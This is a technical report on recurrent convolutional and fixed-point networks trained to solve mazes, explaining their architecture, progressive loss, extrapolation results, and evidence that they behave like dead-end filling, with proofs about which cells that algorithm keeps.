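# Dead-End Filling and Other Maze Algorithms Found in Recurrent Maze-Solving Networks

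## What were the networks trained to do, and how are they built?

Recurrent maze-solving networks are small neural networks that take a picture of a maze and return a picture of the route through it. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the function gives the right answers on a set of examples. These networks apply the same few layers of computation repeatedly, so they can run for more steps after training than they did during it. Researchers at the University of Maryland introduced them in 2021 to find out whether a network could learn a procedure from small problems and apply it to larger ones. The training mazes were nine cells wide, and by 2022 a network of this kind was solving most mazes 201 cells wide, which went beyond what the first results had suggested was possible.

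The training data contains finished routes but not a method for finding them, so researchers have had to work out the networks' procedure afterwards. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, found that one such network behaves much like dead-end filling, a method that erases dead ends until only the route remains. The match is not exact, and how close it is depends on the network's training data and architecture.

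### The task and the training mazes

The input is an ordinary colour (RGB) image. Walls are black, open cells are white, and a red and a green square mark the endpoints, which are the start cell and the goal cell. The output is a mask of the same size, white on every pixel of the shortest route and black everywhere else. Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021) set this task in *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, where they needed a problem that takes many steps of computation. (They were comparing networks that repeat one block of layers with networks whose layers all differ, and at equal depth the two did about equally well.)

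Strictly speaking, the network gives each pixel two scores, one for "off the route" and one for "on the route", and the higher score wins. Training then reduces the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the pixels:

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{i,y_i}}}{e^{s_{i,0}}+e^{s_{i,1}}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pixels, $s_{i,0}$ and $s_{i,1}$ are the two scores of pixel $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the pixel is on the route and 0 if it is not. The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. A pixel adds about 0.01 to the sum if that probability is 99%, and about 0.69 if it is 50%. The formula scores each pixel separately and does not check whether the pixels form a route, so a mask with a small gap in the middle has only a slightly higher loss than a perfect one. The tests are much stricter, since a maze counts as solved only if the whole mask is right.

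The training set holds 50,000 mazes of size 9×9. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) published it in *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples*. *DART* (2026), a paper on training recurrent networks, still takes its mazes from the same package. A randomized depth-first search makes each maze. The generator starts with a grid of rooms, all walled off from one another. It enters one room, picks an unvisited neighbour at random, removes the wall between the two and moves there. When it reaches a room with no unvisited neighbours, it backs up to the last room that still has one, and it continues until it has visited every room.

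A maze made this way is acyclic (it has no loops), and exactly one route joins any two cells. Every training maze therefore has a single correct mask.

A "9×9" maze is 9 cells wide but has only 5×5 rooms, because the other cells are the passages and walls between the rooms. A maze with $g$ rooms a side is therefore $n = 2g - 1$ cells wide. The image uses 2×2 pixels for each cell and adds a black border three pixels thick, so it is $2(n+3)$ pixels wide.

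| Maze size in cells | Rooms | Image size in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9 (training) | 5×5 | 24×24 |
| 13×13 | 7×7 | 32×32 |
| 33×33 | 17×17 | 72×72 |
| 59×59 | 30×30 | 124×124 |
| 201×201 | 101×101 | 408×408 |

A training maze has 25 rooms joined without loops by 24 passages, so 49 of its 81 cells are open. No route can be longer than 49 cells.

According to Knutson and colleagues, the start of every training maze is a dead end, a cell with exactly one open neighbour. In the description published with the dataset, Schwarzschild and colleagues mention no such rule and say that the generator picks both endpoints at random. The papers also disagree on whether red or green marks the start, but this matters little because the route is the same in both directions. If Knutson and colleagues are right about the dead ends, and their account is the more specific one, the networks were never trained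 on a maze with corridors leading off from the start in two directions.

### The 2021 networks and overthinking

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) made the first attempt to train a network on small mazes and have it solve large ones. Their network is a recurrent convolutional network. A convolutional layer computes each pixel's new values from the old values of that pixel and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere in the image, so a network built only from such layers accepts a maze of any size. The recurrent part is a block of four convolutional layers that feeds its output back into itself. One pass through the block is an iteration, and the grid of numbers passed from one iteration to the next is the hidden state.

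The networks were tested on extrapolation, which means solving larger mazes than those in training by running more iterations. Networks trained with 20 iterations on 9×9 mazes solved about half of the 13×13 mazes with 20 iterations and over 70% with 25. Ordinary feed-forward networks have a fixed stack of different layers, so they can't run for longer. They also did worse at the same depth. With 44 layers, they solved 23% of mazes, while recurrent networks solved 30%.

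But the gain did not last. In one run that Schwarzschild and colleagues illustrate, the mask was correct for two iterations and then a few pixels flipped to the wrong answer. Their scoring partly hid this problem because it took the output from whichever iteration the network was most confident about. Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2022) called this decline overthinking and measured it in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*. In their tests, networks of the older design peaked at about 86% on 13×13 mazes, near iteration 40, and then got steadily worse. The same networks solved none of the 59×59 mazes.

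### DT-Net and recall

Bansal and colleagues suspected that the older networks were losing information about the maze. Those networks receive the image only once, at the start, and then rely on the hidden state. Training is imperfect, so each iteration may distort that state slightly, and after hundreds of iterations little information about the maze may remain. To fix this, they added recall, which feeds the original image into the block again at every iteration. The resulting network has three parts and is now known as DT-Net (for "deep thinking"), the name Knutson and colleagues use.

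- The embedding $p$ is one convolutional layer. It turns the three colour values of each pixel into 128 numbers, which form the first hidden state.
- The repeated block $r$ begins with a recall layer, which takes the 128 numbers of the hidden state together with the three colour values of the original image and mixes them back down to 128. Four more convolutional layers follow, with shortcuts that add the input of each pair of layers to its output.
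- The output head $h$ consists of three convolutional layers that reduce the 128 numbers to 32, then 8, then the two scores.

Most of the layers also replace negative values with zero, a standard step without which a stack of convolutions would collapse into a single linear operation. Written out, with $x$ for the image, $\phi_k$ for the hidden state after $k$ iterations and square brackets for stacking two grids together, the network is

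$$\phi_0 = p(x), \qquad \phi_k = r([\phi_{k-1}, x]), \qquad \text{output} = h(\phi_m).$$

The number of iterations $m$ is 30 during training and can be set to any value afterwards. The weights do not change with $m$. There are about 0.78 million of them, which is few by current standards, and nearly all are in the repeated block. The hidden state grows with the maze, from 73,728 numbers for a 24×24 image to almost two million for a 124×124 image.

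Each layer carries information one pixel in every direction. Each iteration applies five layers, so information can travel five pixels, or two and a half cells, per iteration. (Bansal and colleagues equate 2,000 iterations with 10,004 layers, which is five for each iteration plus one for the embedding and three for the head.) Walls don't block this spread, so after four iterations every pixel of a training maze's output can depend on every pixel of its input.

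A signal that ignored the walls could cross the image of a 59×59 maze in 24 iterations, but a procedure that follows the corridors could need about 720, even at full speed, because the longest conceivable route has 1,799 cells. In a 9×9 maze, the longest possible route is 96 pixels and takes about 20 iterations at full speed, within the 30 used in training. The architecture rules out any procedure that moves faster than two and a half cells per iteration, but it allows many others.

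### Progressive loss

Recall gives the network the maze at every iteration, but the network could still learn a routine with exactly 30 steps. Such a routine might do one thing at iteration 5 and another at iteration 29, and would have no useful step for iteration 300. To discourage this, Bansal and colleagues added a training term called progressive loss, which rewards the network for improving a partial solution taken from a random iteration.

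1. Draw a random whole number $j$ between 0 and $m-1$, and another, $k$, between 1 and $m-j$.
2. Run the network for $j$ iterations without tracking gradients, the derivatives that tell the training procedure how to change the weights. This yields a half-finished hidden state, for which the weights get neither credit nor blame.
3. Continue from that state for $k$ more iterations, read out the mask and compute its loss, $L_{\text{prog}}$.
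4. Separately, run all $m$ iterations from the beginning and compute the ordinary loss, $L_{\text{full}}$.
5. Change the weights so as to reduce $(1-\alpha)L_{\text{full}} + \alpha L_{\text{prog}}$.

Because $j$ varies, the network cannot rely on knowing how many iterations have passed, so training rewards a step that improves the hidden state whenever it is applied. The randomness seems to help. On a related task, computing the running parities of a bit string, fixing $j$ at 0 lowered accuracy on 512-bit strings from 97% to 90%.

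For mazes, the best weight for the progressive loss term was $\alpha = 0.01$, the smallest non-zero value that Bansal and colleagues tried. Even at this weight, networks with recall averaged 97% on 59×59 mazes with progressive loss, compared with 83% without it. The uncertainty was less than one point with progressive loss and 15 points without it, so the term may help as much by making training reliable as by raising the best result. Without recall, progressive loss made almost no difference, and accuracy stayed at 86% on 13×13 mazes and at zero on 59×59 mazes.

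A different loss could also prevent the networks from extrapolating to larger mazes. In a preliminary experiment, Bansal and colleagues penalized long run times by weighting later iterations more heavily. The resulting networks fitted the training mazes and solved 94% of 33×33 mazes, but none of the 59×59 mazes. Success at one size therefore doesn't show that a network has learned a general method.

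### How far DT-Net got

The main results date from 2022. The 97% accuracy on 59×59 mazes is an average over several training runs, and accuracy peaked after 984 iterations. The average excludes runs that failed to reach 99% accuracy on the training mazes, as one in five of the maze networks with recall did. On 13×13 mazes, where the older networks' accuracy had peaked and then declined, accuracy rose above 99.8% and stayed there.

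Bansal and colleagues then tested DT-Net up to the limits of their hardware. It solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201×201. Of the 26 it failed, 20 had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464, and none had more than seven. They also show one 801×801 maze that the network solved after 20,000 iterations, though it had trained with only 30.

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2022) put the code and a trained copy of the maze network online in the repository *deep thinking*. Knutson and colleagues ran the network with pretrained weights on newly generated mazes from 9×9 to 99×99. With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved all 100 mazes at each size. The extrapolation therefore holds beyond the original test files, at least for mazes that, like the original ones, are acyclic and begin in a dead end.

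### PI-Net, a network defined by its resting point

The second network in this story drops the fixed number of iterations. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, used a repeated block modelled on that of Bansal and colleagues, but they defined the answer as a fixed point, a hidden state that a further iteration leaves unchanged. If $f$ is the block and $x$ the maze, the network looks for a state $z^*$ with

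$$z^* = f(x, z^*)$$

and the output head reads the mask from $z^*$. The simplest way to find such a state is to iterate until nothing changes. Another is to hand the equation $f(x,z) - z = 0$ to a general equation solver such as Broyden's method, which uses the results of earlier guesses to choose the next one and so does not have to follow the network's own steps.

Because only the final state matters, implicit differentiation can give the training gradient directly from the fixed-point equation, without tracing back through every step that led there. Anil and colleagues first trained their implicit maze networks for 150 passes through the data in the ordinary way, with 32 iterations, and then for another 100 passes with the implicit gradient.

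Anil and colleagues wanted networks to have path independence, meaning that for a given input, the hidden state ends up behaving the same way wherever it started. They illustrate this with two rules. Repeatedly replacing a number $z$ with $(z+1)/2$ brings it closer to 1 from any starting value, whereas if $z$ is repeatedly replaced with $z+1$, its value after a hundred steps depends entirely on its starting value. A path-independent network can run for longer without harm, which extrapolation requires. It also needs recall (which Anil and colleagues call input injection), because if its starting state stops mattering and it never receives the maze again, it would give every maze the same answer.

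The best-performing network from that paper is now called PI-Net. It has 0.78 million weights, the same as DT-Net, and was trained on the same 9×9 mazes. Its training encourages path independence by starting half of each batch from zeros and half from random noise, and by varying the maximum number of solver steps.

PI-Net extrapolates well, but less far. In the size tests by Knutson and colleagues, it was nearly perfect on smaller mazes, but its accuracy fell beyond 59×59, and 3,000 iterations gave the same accuracy as 1,000. The original code limits how much PI-Net's equation solver, Broyden's method, can store about its earlier steps. With the original limit of 40, PI-Net failed on every 49×49 maze, and Knutson and colleagues raised the limit to 1,000 before running their comparison. Some of PI-Net's shortfall could therefore come from the solver rather than from what the weights have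 learned.

By the end of 2022, two networks trained on nothing larger than a 5×5 grid of rooms could solve mazes with hundreds of rooms or more. Bansal and colleagues described theirs as a system that "autonomously synthesizes a scalable algorithm", but they did not identify the algorithm. Their accuracy figures could not identify it either, because every correct method produces the same mask in an acyclic maze. A network might flood the corridors outward from the start and trace the route back from the goal, search from both endpoints until the two searches meet, or skip searching for the route and erase everything that cannot be part of it. All of these methods would score 100%, and it was still unknown which of them, if any, the networks had learned.

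## What is dead-end filling, and on which mazes does it work?

Dead-end filling solves a maze by repeatedly walling off dead ends, other than the start and the goal, until none are left. These cells cannot lie on the route, because anyone who enters one has to leave the same way. Walling one off can expose a new dead end one cell further back. In an acyclic maze, only the cells on the route remain open.

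Most classical maze methods suit someone walking inside the maze, who might keep one hand on the wall or chalk the corridors already visited. Dead-end filling needs a view of the whole maze, so it works well with a pencil on a printed maze but doesn't help someone lost inside one. Breadth-first search, which spreads outward from the start, can also work with a view of the whole maze, but it has to record how it reached each cell, while dead-end filling stores only the maze itself.

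*Cellular Automata for Solving Mazes* (Nayfeh, 1993) presents the method as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow one rule and respond only to their immediate neighbours. Any open cell except the start and goal turns into a wall if it has walls on at least three of its four sides. Nayfeh points out that a user can stop the process after any round and restart it from the current grid alone, whereas a recursive search would also need its saved list of unfinished junctions. A recurrent network can similarly resume from its hidden state.

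### The rule

Treat the maze as a graph whose nodes are the open cells, and call two cells neighbours if they share a side. Let $s$ and $t$ be the endpoints, and let $o_v^{(k)}$ be 1 if cell $v$ is still open after $k$ rounds and 0 if it is not. In the parallel version of dead-end filling, every cell updates at once:

$$o_v^{(k+1)}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v=s \text{ or } v=t,\\ 1 & \text{if } o_v^{(k)}=1 \text{ and } S_v^{(k)}\ge 2,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad S_v^{(k)}=\sum_{u\sim v}o_u^{(k)}$$

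Here $u\sim v$ means that $u$ and $v$ are neighbours, so $S_v^{(k)}$ is the number of $v$'s neighbours that are still open. An open cell stays open if it is an endpoint or has at least two open neighbours.

Closed cells never reopen, so each round either closes at least one more cell or changes nothing, and the process has to stop. *Network dismantling* (2016), a paper on breaking up networks by removing nodes, uses the same one-way update, without the protected endpoints, to test whether a network contains loops. Equivalently, a node disappears once all but one of its neighbours have disappeared. In a maze, this means that a junction stays open until all but one of its corridors have closed.

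### How a convolution can compute it

The rule needs a sum over neighbours and a threshold. A convolution gives the sum. For the threshold, a network can use the operation that replaces negative values with zero, whose usual name is ReLU. For any whole number $S$ from 0 upwards,

$$\text{ReLU}(S-1)-\text{ReLU}(S-2)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } S\le 1,\\ 1 & \text{if } S\ge 2.\end{cases}$$

With three open neighbours, for instance, the left side is $2-1=1$, and with one it is $0-0=0$.

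The full rule also has to check that the cell itself is open and make an exception for the endpoints. Both conditions fit into the same sum. Let $e_v$ be 1 at the endpoints and 0 elsewhere, and compute

$$T_v = 3\,o_v + S_v + 2\,e_v, \qquad o_v^{\text{new}}=\text{ReLU}(T_v-4)-\text{ReLU}(T_v-5).$$

The result is 1 exactly when $T_v$ is at least 5. A closed cell has $T_v\le 4$ even if all four of its neighbours are open, so it stays closed. An open cell gets 3 for being open and needs two open neighbours to reach 5. An endpoint gets 2 more, so it reaches 5 without any open neighbours and always stays open. The convolution applies a 3×3 kernel to the map of open cells, with a 3 in the centre, a 1 on each side and zeros in the corners. On the map of endpoints, the kernel has only a 2 in the centre. Recall supplies the endpoint map at every iteration.

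DT-Net works on pixels, and each maze cell is a 2×2 block of them. The rule would erase nothing if it ran on single pixels, because every pixel in an open block has two open neighbours inside that block. It works if each pixel instead counts the open pixels two steps away in the four directions, since those belong to the neighbouring cells. Two consecutive 3×3 layers can reach that far. DT-Net applies five layers per iteration, so in principle it has room for two rounds of filling per iteration, or 60 rounds in the 30 iterations of training. A 9×9 maze never needs more than 47, because it has 49 open cells and two of them are endpoints. The architecture could therefore implement the whole algorithm and leave most of its 128 channels unused, but we can't infer from this what the trained weights do.

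### Why only the route survives

A set of open cells is *self-supporting* if it contains both endpoints and every other cell in it has at least two neighbours in the set. Dead-end filling cannot fill any cell in such a set.

Filling never erases a cell of a self-supporting set. If it did, the rest of the set would still be open when the first cell was erased, so that cell would have at least two open neighbours, and the rule does not allow such a cell to be erased. The cells left when filling stops also form a self-supporting set, because they include the endpoints and each of the others has at least two open neighbours (otherwise filling would have continued). Filling therefore always ends with the largest self-supporting set, which contains all the others.

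This argument did not assume any order of erasure, so the order doesn't affect the result. A solver can close all the current dead ends at once, follow one branch back to its junction before starting on the next, or pick dead ends at random. Nayfeh's sample code sweeps across the grid and changes cells as it goes, so changes to earlier cells affect how it treats later ones in the same sweep. It needs a different number of sweeps from the parallel version but leaves the same cells open.

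In a connected maze without loops, dead-end filling leaves exactly the route open. The route stays open because each of its cells between the endpoints has a route cell on either side, so none of them becomes a dead end. If any cells off the route were also still open when filling finished, consider the one farthest from the route. Because the maze has no loops, only one of its neighbours is nearer to the route, and any others are farther away and already filled. That cell would have at most one open neighbour, so filling could not have finished.

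In the parallel version, the number of rounds equals the depth of the deepest dead-end branch, measured in cells from the route to the farthest tip. The tip of a branch is filled in round 1, and any other cell off the route is filled one round after the last of the cells beyond it. Its neighbour on the route side stays open longer, because until this cell is filled, that neighbour has open cells on both sides. The length of the route doesn't matter. A maze that consists of one long winding corridor from start to goal needs no rounds, because it is already solved.

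Computer scientists call this kind of process peeling. Jiang, Mitzenmacher and Thaler (2013), in *Parallel Peeling Algorithms*, analysed a general version in which each round removes every node with fewer than $k$ connections. For random hypergraphs, whose connections can join more than two nodes, they found that below a certain density peeling removes everything in a number of rounds that grows only like $\log\log n$ for $n$ nodes. Filling a maze takes many more rounds, because a corridor can only shrink from its tip, by one cell per round. The depth-first generator used for the training mazes increases the number further, since it tends to produce a few long dead ends rather than many short ones.

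The order of erasure can still matter to a solver that makes mistakes. Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, trained small transformers to label each open cell of an acyclic maze as on or off the route. These were masked diffusion models, which can fill in the labels in any order and normally start with those they are most confident about. Kim and No compared this with the order used in dead-end filling, which labels the dead ends first, then the cells that become dead ends once those are removed, and the route last. On mazes whose route contained an unbranched corridor of at least 60 cells, the dead-end order raised the share of perfect answers from 93% to 100% for a model with standard training. For two models whose training had favoured confident guesses, the share rose from 56% to 100% and from 67.5% to 98.5%. The benefit was less consistent on mazes with shorter corridors.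 With a minimum corridor of 20 cells, the standard model did slightly worse with the dead-end order (94.3%) than with its normal order (99.0%).

Their explanation is that a cell in the middle of a long corridor looks the same whether or not the corridor leads anywhere. Dead-end filling avoids this problem by waiting to decide on a cell until its neighbours determine the answer. Kim and No computed the order from the maze and gave it to the model, so the experiment shows that the order is useful but not whether a network would find it unaided.

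### A worked example, with and without loops

In the diagram below, letters are cells and lines join neighbours.

```
        e --- f
        |     |
  s --- a --- b --- t
        |     |
        c     g --- h
        |     |     |
        d     j --- i
```

With only six of these cells, the maze consists of the route s–a–b–t and the dead-end branch a–c–d. Cell d has one open neighbour, so it closes in round 1. That leaves c with only a as an open neighbour, so c closes in round 2. Cell a still has s and b, and b has a and t, so nothing changes in round 3. Only the route is left after two rounds, which is the depth of the branch. The endpoints s and t also have only one neighbour each, so if they were not protected, filling would close the route from both ends.

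Adding e and f opens a second route from a to b. Each has two open neighbours, even after filling closes c and d, so neither is a dead end. Filling therefore ends with both routes open. The route s–a–b–t takes three steps and the other takes five, but the rule cannot choose the shorter one because it does not compare lengths.

The last addition is the loop g–h–i–j, joined to the rest of the maze by a single corridor from b to g. The loop doesn't help anyone reach the goal, since the only way out is back through g and b. But g has three open neighbours and h, i and j have two each, so dead-end filling leaves the whole loop open. It ends with ten of the twelve cells open, while the correct mask has only four.

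The loop would also survive if five more cells separated it from b, and those five would stay open too, since each has an open cell on either side. The cells left open resemble what graph theorists call the 2-core of a graph, which Torres (2020), in *Non-backtracking Spectrum*, defines as the largest part in which every node has at least two neighbours. *Critical-exponent spectra and rank two inverse realization on biregular trees* (2026) describes the corresponding core as the loops and the "bridge paths" between them, without the stems that hang off. The only difference in a maze is that the start and goal are never filled. An extra corridor outside the maze, running from the start to the goal, would protect them in the same way, because in a connected maze it makes every route between them part of a loop. Dead-end filling keeps exactly the 2-core of this enlarged maze, minus the extra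 corridor.

So filling leaves every route between the endpoints, every loop, and every corridor that connects one of these to another. It erases only branches that contain neither a loop nor an endpoint. The remaining cells always include the shortest route, but they match it exactly only if the maze has no loops. Even one loop far from the route leaves extra cells in the mask, because a shortest route can't include every cell of a loop.

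Descriptions of the method often miss this. Nayfeh writes that the cells left at the end mark the solution or solutions, which is true of the second route in the example but false of the attached loop. Chris Pressey's 2009 account, in catseye.tc's *The Jaccia and Jacciata Cellular Automata*, is more accurate. Jaccia imitates a slime mould that fills a maze with food at both ends, and a slime cell survives if at least two of its four neighbours are food or slime. Pressey notes that closed circular paths of slime survive too. A companion automaton, Jacciata, finds the shortest path if there is only one, but it needs different labels for the two food sources and extra cell states for a shoot that explores the maze. Some variants of dead-end filling also seal off attached loops, but they must detect that a whole region has only one entrance, which cannot be determined from a cell's four neighbours.

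### Signals from the endpoints

A quite different procedure gives the same answers. *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, an Alignment Forum post about a network of the DT-Net design, describes a recipe that leads to it. The recipe marks the endpoints positive and the dead ends negative, and both kinds of mark spread along the corridors. A junction stays unmarked until all but one of its corridors are marked. It then becomes positive if any of those corridors is positive, and negative otherwise.

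This is only the post's rough description, and following it literally would sometimes fail. If positive paint reaches a junction from both directions along the route while a long side branch is still blank, the paint flows into the branch. To prevent this, the procedure must track the directions from which the paint arrived, and doing so makes the negative paint unnecessary.

The resulting procedure works as follows. Each endpoint sends a signal to all its neighbours. A signal that enters a cell moves on to every neighbour except the one it has just come from, so it splits at junctions and dies in dead ends. When no signal can reach anywhere new, keep the endpoints and every cell that signals have entered from at least two different neighbours. In symbols, let $m_{u\to v}$ be 1 once a signal has passed from $u$ to $v$. Then

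$$m_{v\to w}=1 \ \text{ if } v \text{ is an endpoint, or if } m_{u\to v}=1 \text{ for some } u\ne w,$$

and the procedure keeps a cell $v$ that is not an endpoint if $\sum_{u} m_{u\to v}\ge 2$.

This works in an acyclic maze because a cell on the route gets one signal from the side of the start and another from the side of the goal. For a cell on a side branch, the start and the goal lie in the same direction, so every signal enters through the same neighbour.

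In any connected maze, including one with loops, the signal procedure keeps exactly the same cells as dead-end filling. Although it starts from the endpoints, it doesn't remove any attached loops that filling leaves. The proof below was derived for this report rather than quoted from a known theorem, so its steps deserve checking.

First, every cell that the signal procedure keeps also survives filling. By the argument about self-supporting sets, it is enough to show that the kept cells form such a set. Take a kept cell $v$ that is not an endpoint, with signals entering from $u_1$ and $u_2$. The signal from $u_2$ continues through $v$ into $u_1$. If $u_1$ is not an endpoint, the signal it passed to $v$ entered $u_1$ from a cell other than $v$. So signals enter $u_1$ from two different neighbours, and the procedure keeps it. The same holds for $u_2$, so $v$ has two kept neighbours.

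Second, the signals keep every cell that survives filling. Let $v$ be a surviving cell that is not an endpoint. It has at least two surviving neighbours, and we let $u$ be any one of them. It is enough to find a walk that first steps from $v$ to $u$, never turns straight back, and ends at an endpoint, because a signal can follow that walk in reverse and enter $v$ from $u$.

- If some path leads from $u$ to an endpoint without passing through $v$, then the step from $v$ to $u$ followed by that path is such a walk.
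- If there is no such path, the region beyond $u$ contains no endpoint. Walk into it through $u$, staying on surviving cells. Each of them has at least two surviving neighbours, so there is always a way on that does not turn straight back. The maze is finite, so the walk sooner or later meets a cell that it has already visited, and this closes a loop. Go once round the loop and then back along the outward path to $v$. (If the loop closed at $v$, the walk is already there.) The maze is connected, so a path leads from $v$ to an endpoint, and it cannot start back into the region just explored, because there is no endpoint there.

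The attached loop in the diagram illustrates the second case. A signal enters the loop from b, goes around it and comes out without turning back, so g gets signals both from b and from inside the loop. Torres gives a closely related fact for graphs without endpoints: a step in a given direction belongs to a closed walk that never turns back if and only if the step lies inside the 2-core.

The equivalence requires a connected maze. If a maze had a separate ring of open cells that no corridor joined to the rest, filling would keep the ring, but no signal would ever reach it, so a network's final output could be used to distinguish the two procedures. The looped mazes in the tests by Knutson and colleagues have no such rings, because opening extra walls in a connected maze cannot cut anything off. On connected mazes, a network that carried out either procedure perfectly would give the same mask,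 including the same wrong mask when there are loops.

Knutson and colleagues allow for this problem in their choice of words. They use "emulate" for a network whose outputs agree with those of an algorithm, and they treat agreement between the intermediate steps as a stronger kind of match. For these two procedures, the intermediate steps are very different. In the full twelve-cell example, they run like this:

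| Cells | Dead-end filling | Signals from the endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| d | closes in round 1 | entered from one side only |
| c | closes in round 2 | entered from one side only |
| a, b | open throughout | second signal arrives at step 2 |
| e, f | open throughout | second signal arrives at step 3 |
| i | open throughout | second signal arrives at step 4 |
| h, j | open throughout | second signal arrives at step 5 |
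| g | open throughout | second signal arrives at step 6 |

If we stop dead-end filling early, the mask contains the whole route and some branches that have not yet been erased. If we stop the signals early and show the cells confirmed so far, the mask is missing part of the route and, in an acyclic maze, includes no cells off it. On an acyclic route of $L$ steps, a cell $i$ steps from the start gets its second signal at step $\max(i, L-i)$, so the route appears first in the middle and grows outward to the endpoints. Filling takes as many rounds as the deepest branch has cells, whereas the signals need $L-1$ steps to confirm the whole route. A maze with a long route and short side branches would therefore clearly distinguish the two procedures, provided that we can read the network's mask while the network is still running.

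## What do the networks' outputs show from one iteration to the next?

A recurrent network's output head normally turns the last hidden state into a mask, but it accepts any hidden state, so researchers can apply it after every iteration and compare the results. In the resulting images, dead ends tend to disappear first, leaving the route, as they would under dead-end filling. However, the images cover only a handful of mazes, and most of the conclusions rest on visual inspection.

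### What an unfinished answer means

The most informative thing to plot is the difference between a pixel's two scores. After $k$ iterations, this difference and the probability that it stands for are

$$d_i^{(k)} = s_{i,1}^{(k)} - s_{i,0}^{(k)}, \qquad P_i^{(k)} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d_i^{(k)}}}.$$

A difference of 0 means the network gives pixel $i$ a 50% chance of being on the route, +3 means about 95%, and −3 means about 5%. The mask keeps only the sign of the difference. Early in a run, when many corridors have a difference near zero, a tiny shift in the scores could turn all of them from black to white, so the mask alone can be misleading.

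Training puts little pressure on these early answers. The ordinary loss scores only the output of iteration 30. Progressive loss scores the output of a random iteration, but the way it draws its two random numbers favours late ones. With 30 training iterations, the chance that the scored run ends at iteration $t$ is

$$\frac{1}{30}\sum_{j=0}^{t-1}\frac{1}{30-j}.$$

Runs end after 22.75 iterations on average, and only about 7% end within the first ten. Progressive loss also had a weight of just 1% in the best maze setting that Bansal and colleagues found. The order in which corridors go dark is therefore mostly a by-product of how the network reaches its final answer. That makes the order better evidence about the procedure than a display the network was trained to produce, but it also means that the output head may leave out some of what the hidden state contains.

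### Early descriptions

In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues plotted their networks' confidence in each pixel at successive iterations. Several candidate routes appeared early, and later iterations narrowed them to one. This is evidence against tracing a single path outward from the start, which would show up as one growing line. The plots fit the erasure of dead ends well, since a half-finished erasure leaves the route and the branches not yet erased. But a network that followed many paths in parallel and dropped the failures would produce similar plots. The networks were also older ones without recall, so DT-Net may work differently.

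In 2023, an AI Safety Camp team planning to study how transformers solve mazes gave a more specific description. In a list of hypotheses, the team mentioned that a recurrent convolutional network trained on maze images seemed to solve acyclic mazes by "back-filling". In back-filling, each iteration discards every node that has only one neighbour left, except for the start and the goal. This is almost the same rule as dead-end filling.

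If a node is a room, as it is elsewhere in the team's plans, then discarding one node per iteration removes two cells, the room and the passage that leads out of it. The architecture allows at most two and a half cells per iteration, so the description is possible, but the team gave no measurements to support it. Michael Ivanitskiy, who led the project, later co-wrote the paper by Knutson and colleagues, so their finding and the earlier remark are not fully independent.

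### Forty iterations on one maze

The two-paint recipe in the previous section comes from an experiment that Adrià Garriga-Alonso ran in February 2023 at FAR AI, a research organisation. He published it after he and his colleagues had moved on to studying a network that plays a different puzzle. Garriga-Alonso trained the network of Bansal and colleagues on 9×9 mazes, gave it a single 33×33 maze, and plotted the score difference after each of 40 iterations. The larger maze has 577 open cells, compared with 49 in a training maze.

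He proposed the two-paint rule based on these plots, in which positive paint spreads from the endpoints, negative paint spreads from the dead ends, and each junction stays unpainted until all but one of its corridors are painted.

The network could find all the dead ends in one iteration, however large the maze. Before any filling, every dead end is a room, because every passage connects two rooms. The cells diagonal to a room are walls, so a dead end is an open cell with walls in seven of the eight cells around it. That pattern fits in a window of 6×6 pixels. Including the embedding and the output head, the output after one iteration depends on everything up to nine pixels away, so all the dead ends could turn dark at once.

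The waiting at junctions cannot go on forever in an acyclic maze. The blank cells contain no loop, so at least one of them has at most one blank neighbour and can be painted. If the maze has a loop, each cell of the unpainted loop has two blank neighbours, so the loop would stay blank forever, whereas plain erasure would leave it open.

The negative half of the rule is dead-end filling. Garriga-Alonso realised this only later, when he read about maze-solving algorithms. This counts slightly in the rule's favour, since he was not looking for dead-end filling when he examined the plots.

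The positive half is what separates his rule from plain erasure, in which the cells of the route just stay open. It also differs from the procedure with signals from the endpoints, where a cell counts as confirmed only once signals have entered it from two sides. A small maze shows how the three would look while they are running:

```
  s --- a --- b --- c --- d --- e --- t
                    |
                    x
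                    |
                    y
                    |
                    z
```

Suppose that each procedure advances by one cell per step.

| Step | Plain erasure | Two paints | Signals from the endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z closes, all other cells are open | s and t positive, z negative, the rest blank | only s and t confirmed |
| 2 | y closes | a and e positive, y negative | no new cells confirmed |
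| 3 | x closes, finished | b and d positive, x negative | c confirmed |
| 4 | no change | c positive, finished | b and d confirmed |
| 5 | no change | no change | a and e confirmed, finished |

If the network only erases dead ends, its first outputs should show a bright maze with dark tips. Under the two-paint rule, they should show a mostly neutral maze, with brightness spreading from the endpoints and darkness from the tips, and the junctions along the route should be decided last. If the network uses signals and the output shows only confirmed cells, the route should light up first in the middle. Garriga-Alonso's description favours the two-paint rule. However, a network that erased dead ends and was slightly more confident near the coloured squares would produce a similar picture, and telling the two apart would require numerical outputs for the corridors in between.

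### Where the rule cannot be quite right

Taken literally, the rule lets positive paint leak into long side branches, as described in the previous section. DT-Net's accuracy shows that its paint does not leak this way, because long dead ends are common in its test mazes and leaks would make many of the masks wrong.

Positive paint could also leak at the endpoints. An endpoint with two exits would send it down both, although only one can lead to the other endpoint. If the start is always a dead end, this fault would never have appeared there in training, but Knutson and colleagues describe no such restriction on the goal. An endpoint, too, would therefore have to wait to send positive paint until all but one of its corridors had turned negative.

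One way to repair the leak at junctions relies on there being only two endpoints. If positive paint reaches a junction from two sides, those sides lead to the two endpoints, so every other corridor there must be a dead end. The junction could then send negative paint into those corridors. A long side branch would darken from both its tip and its mouth, while plain erasure would darken it only from the tip.

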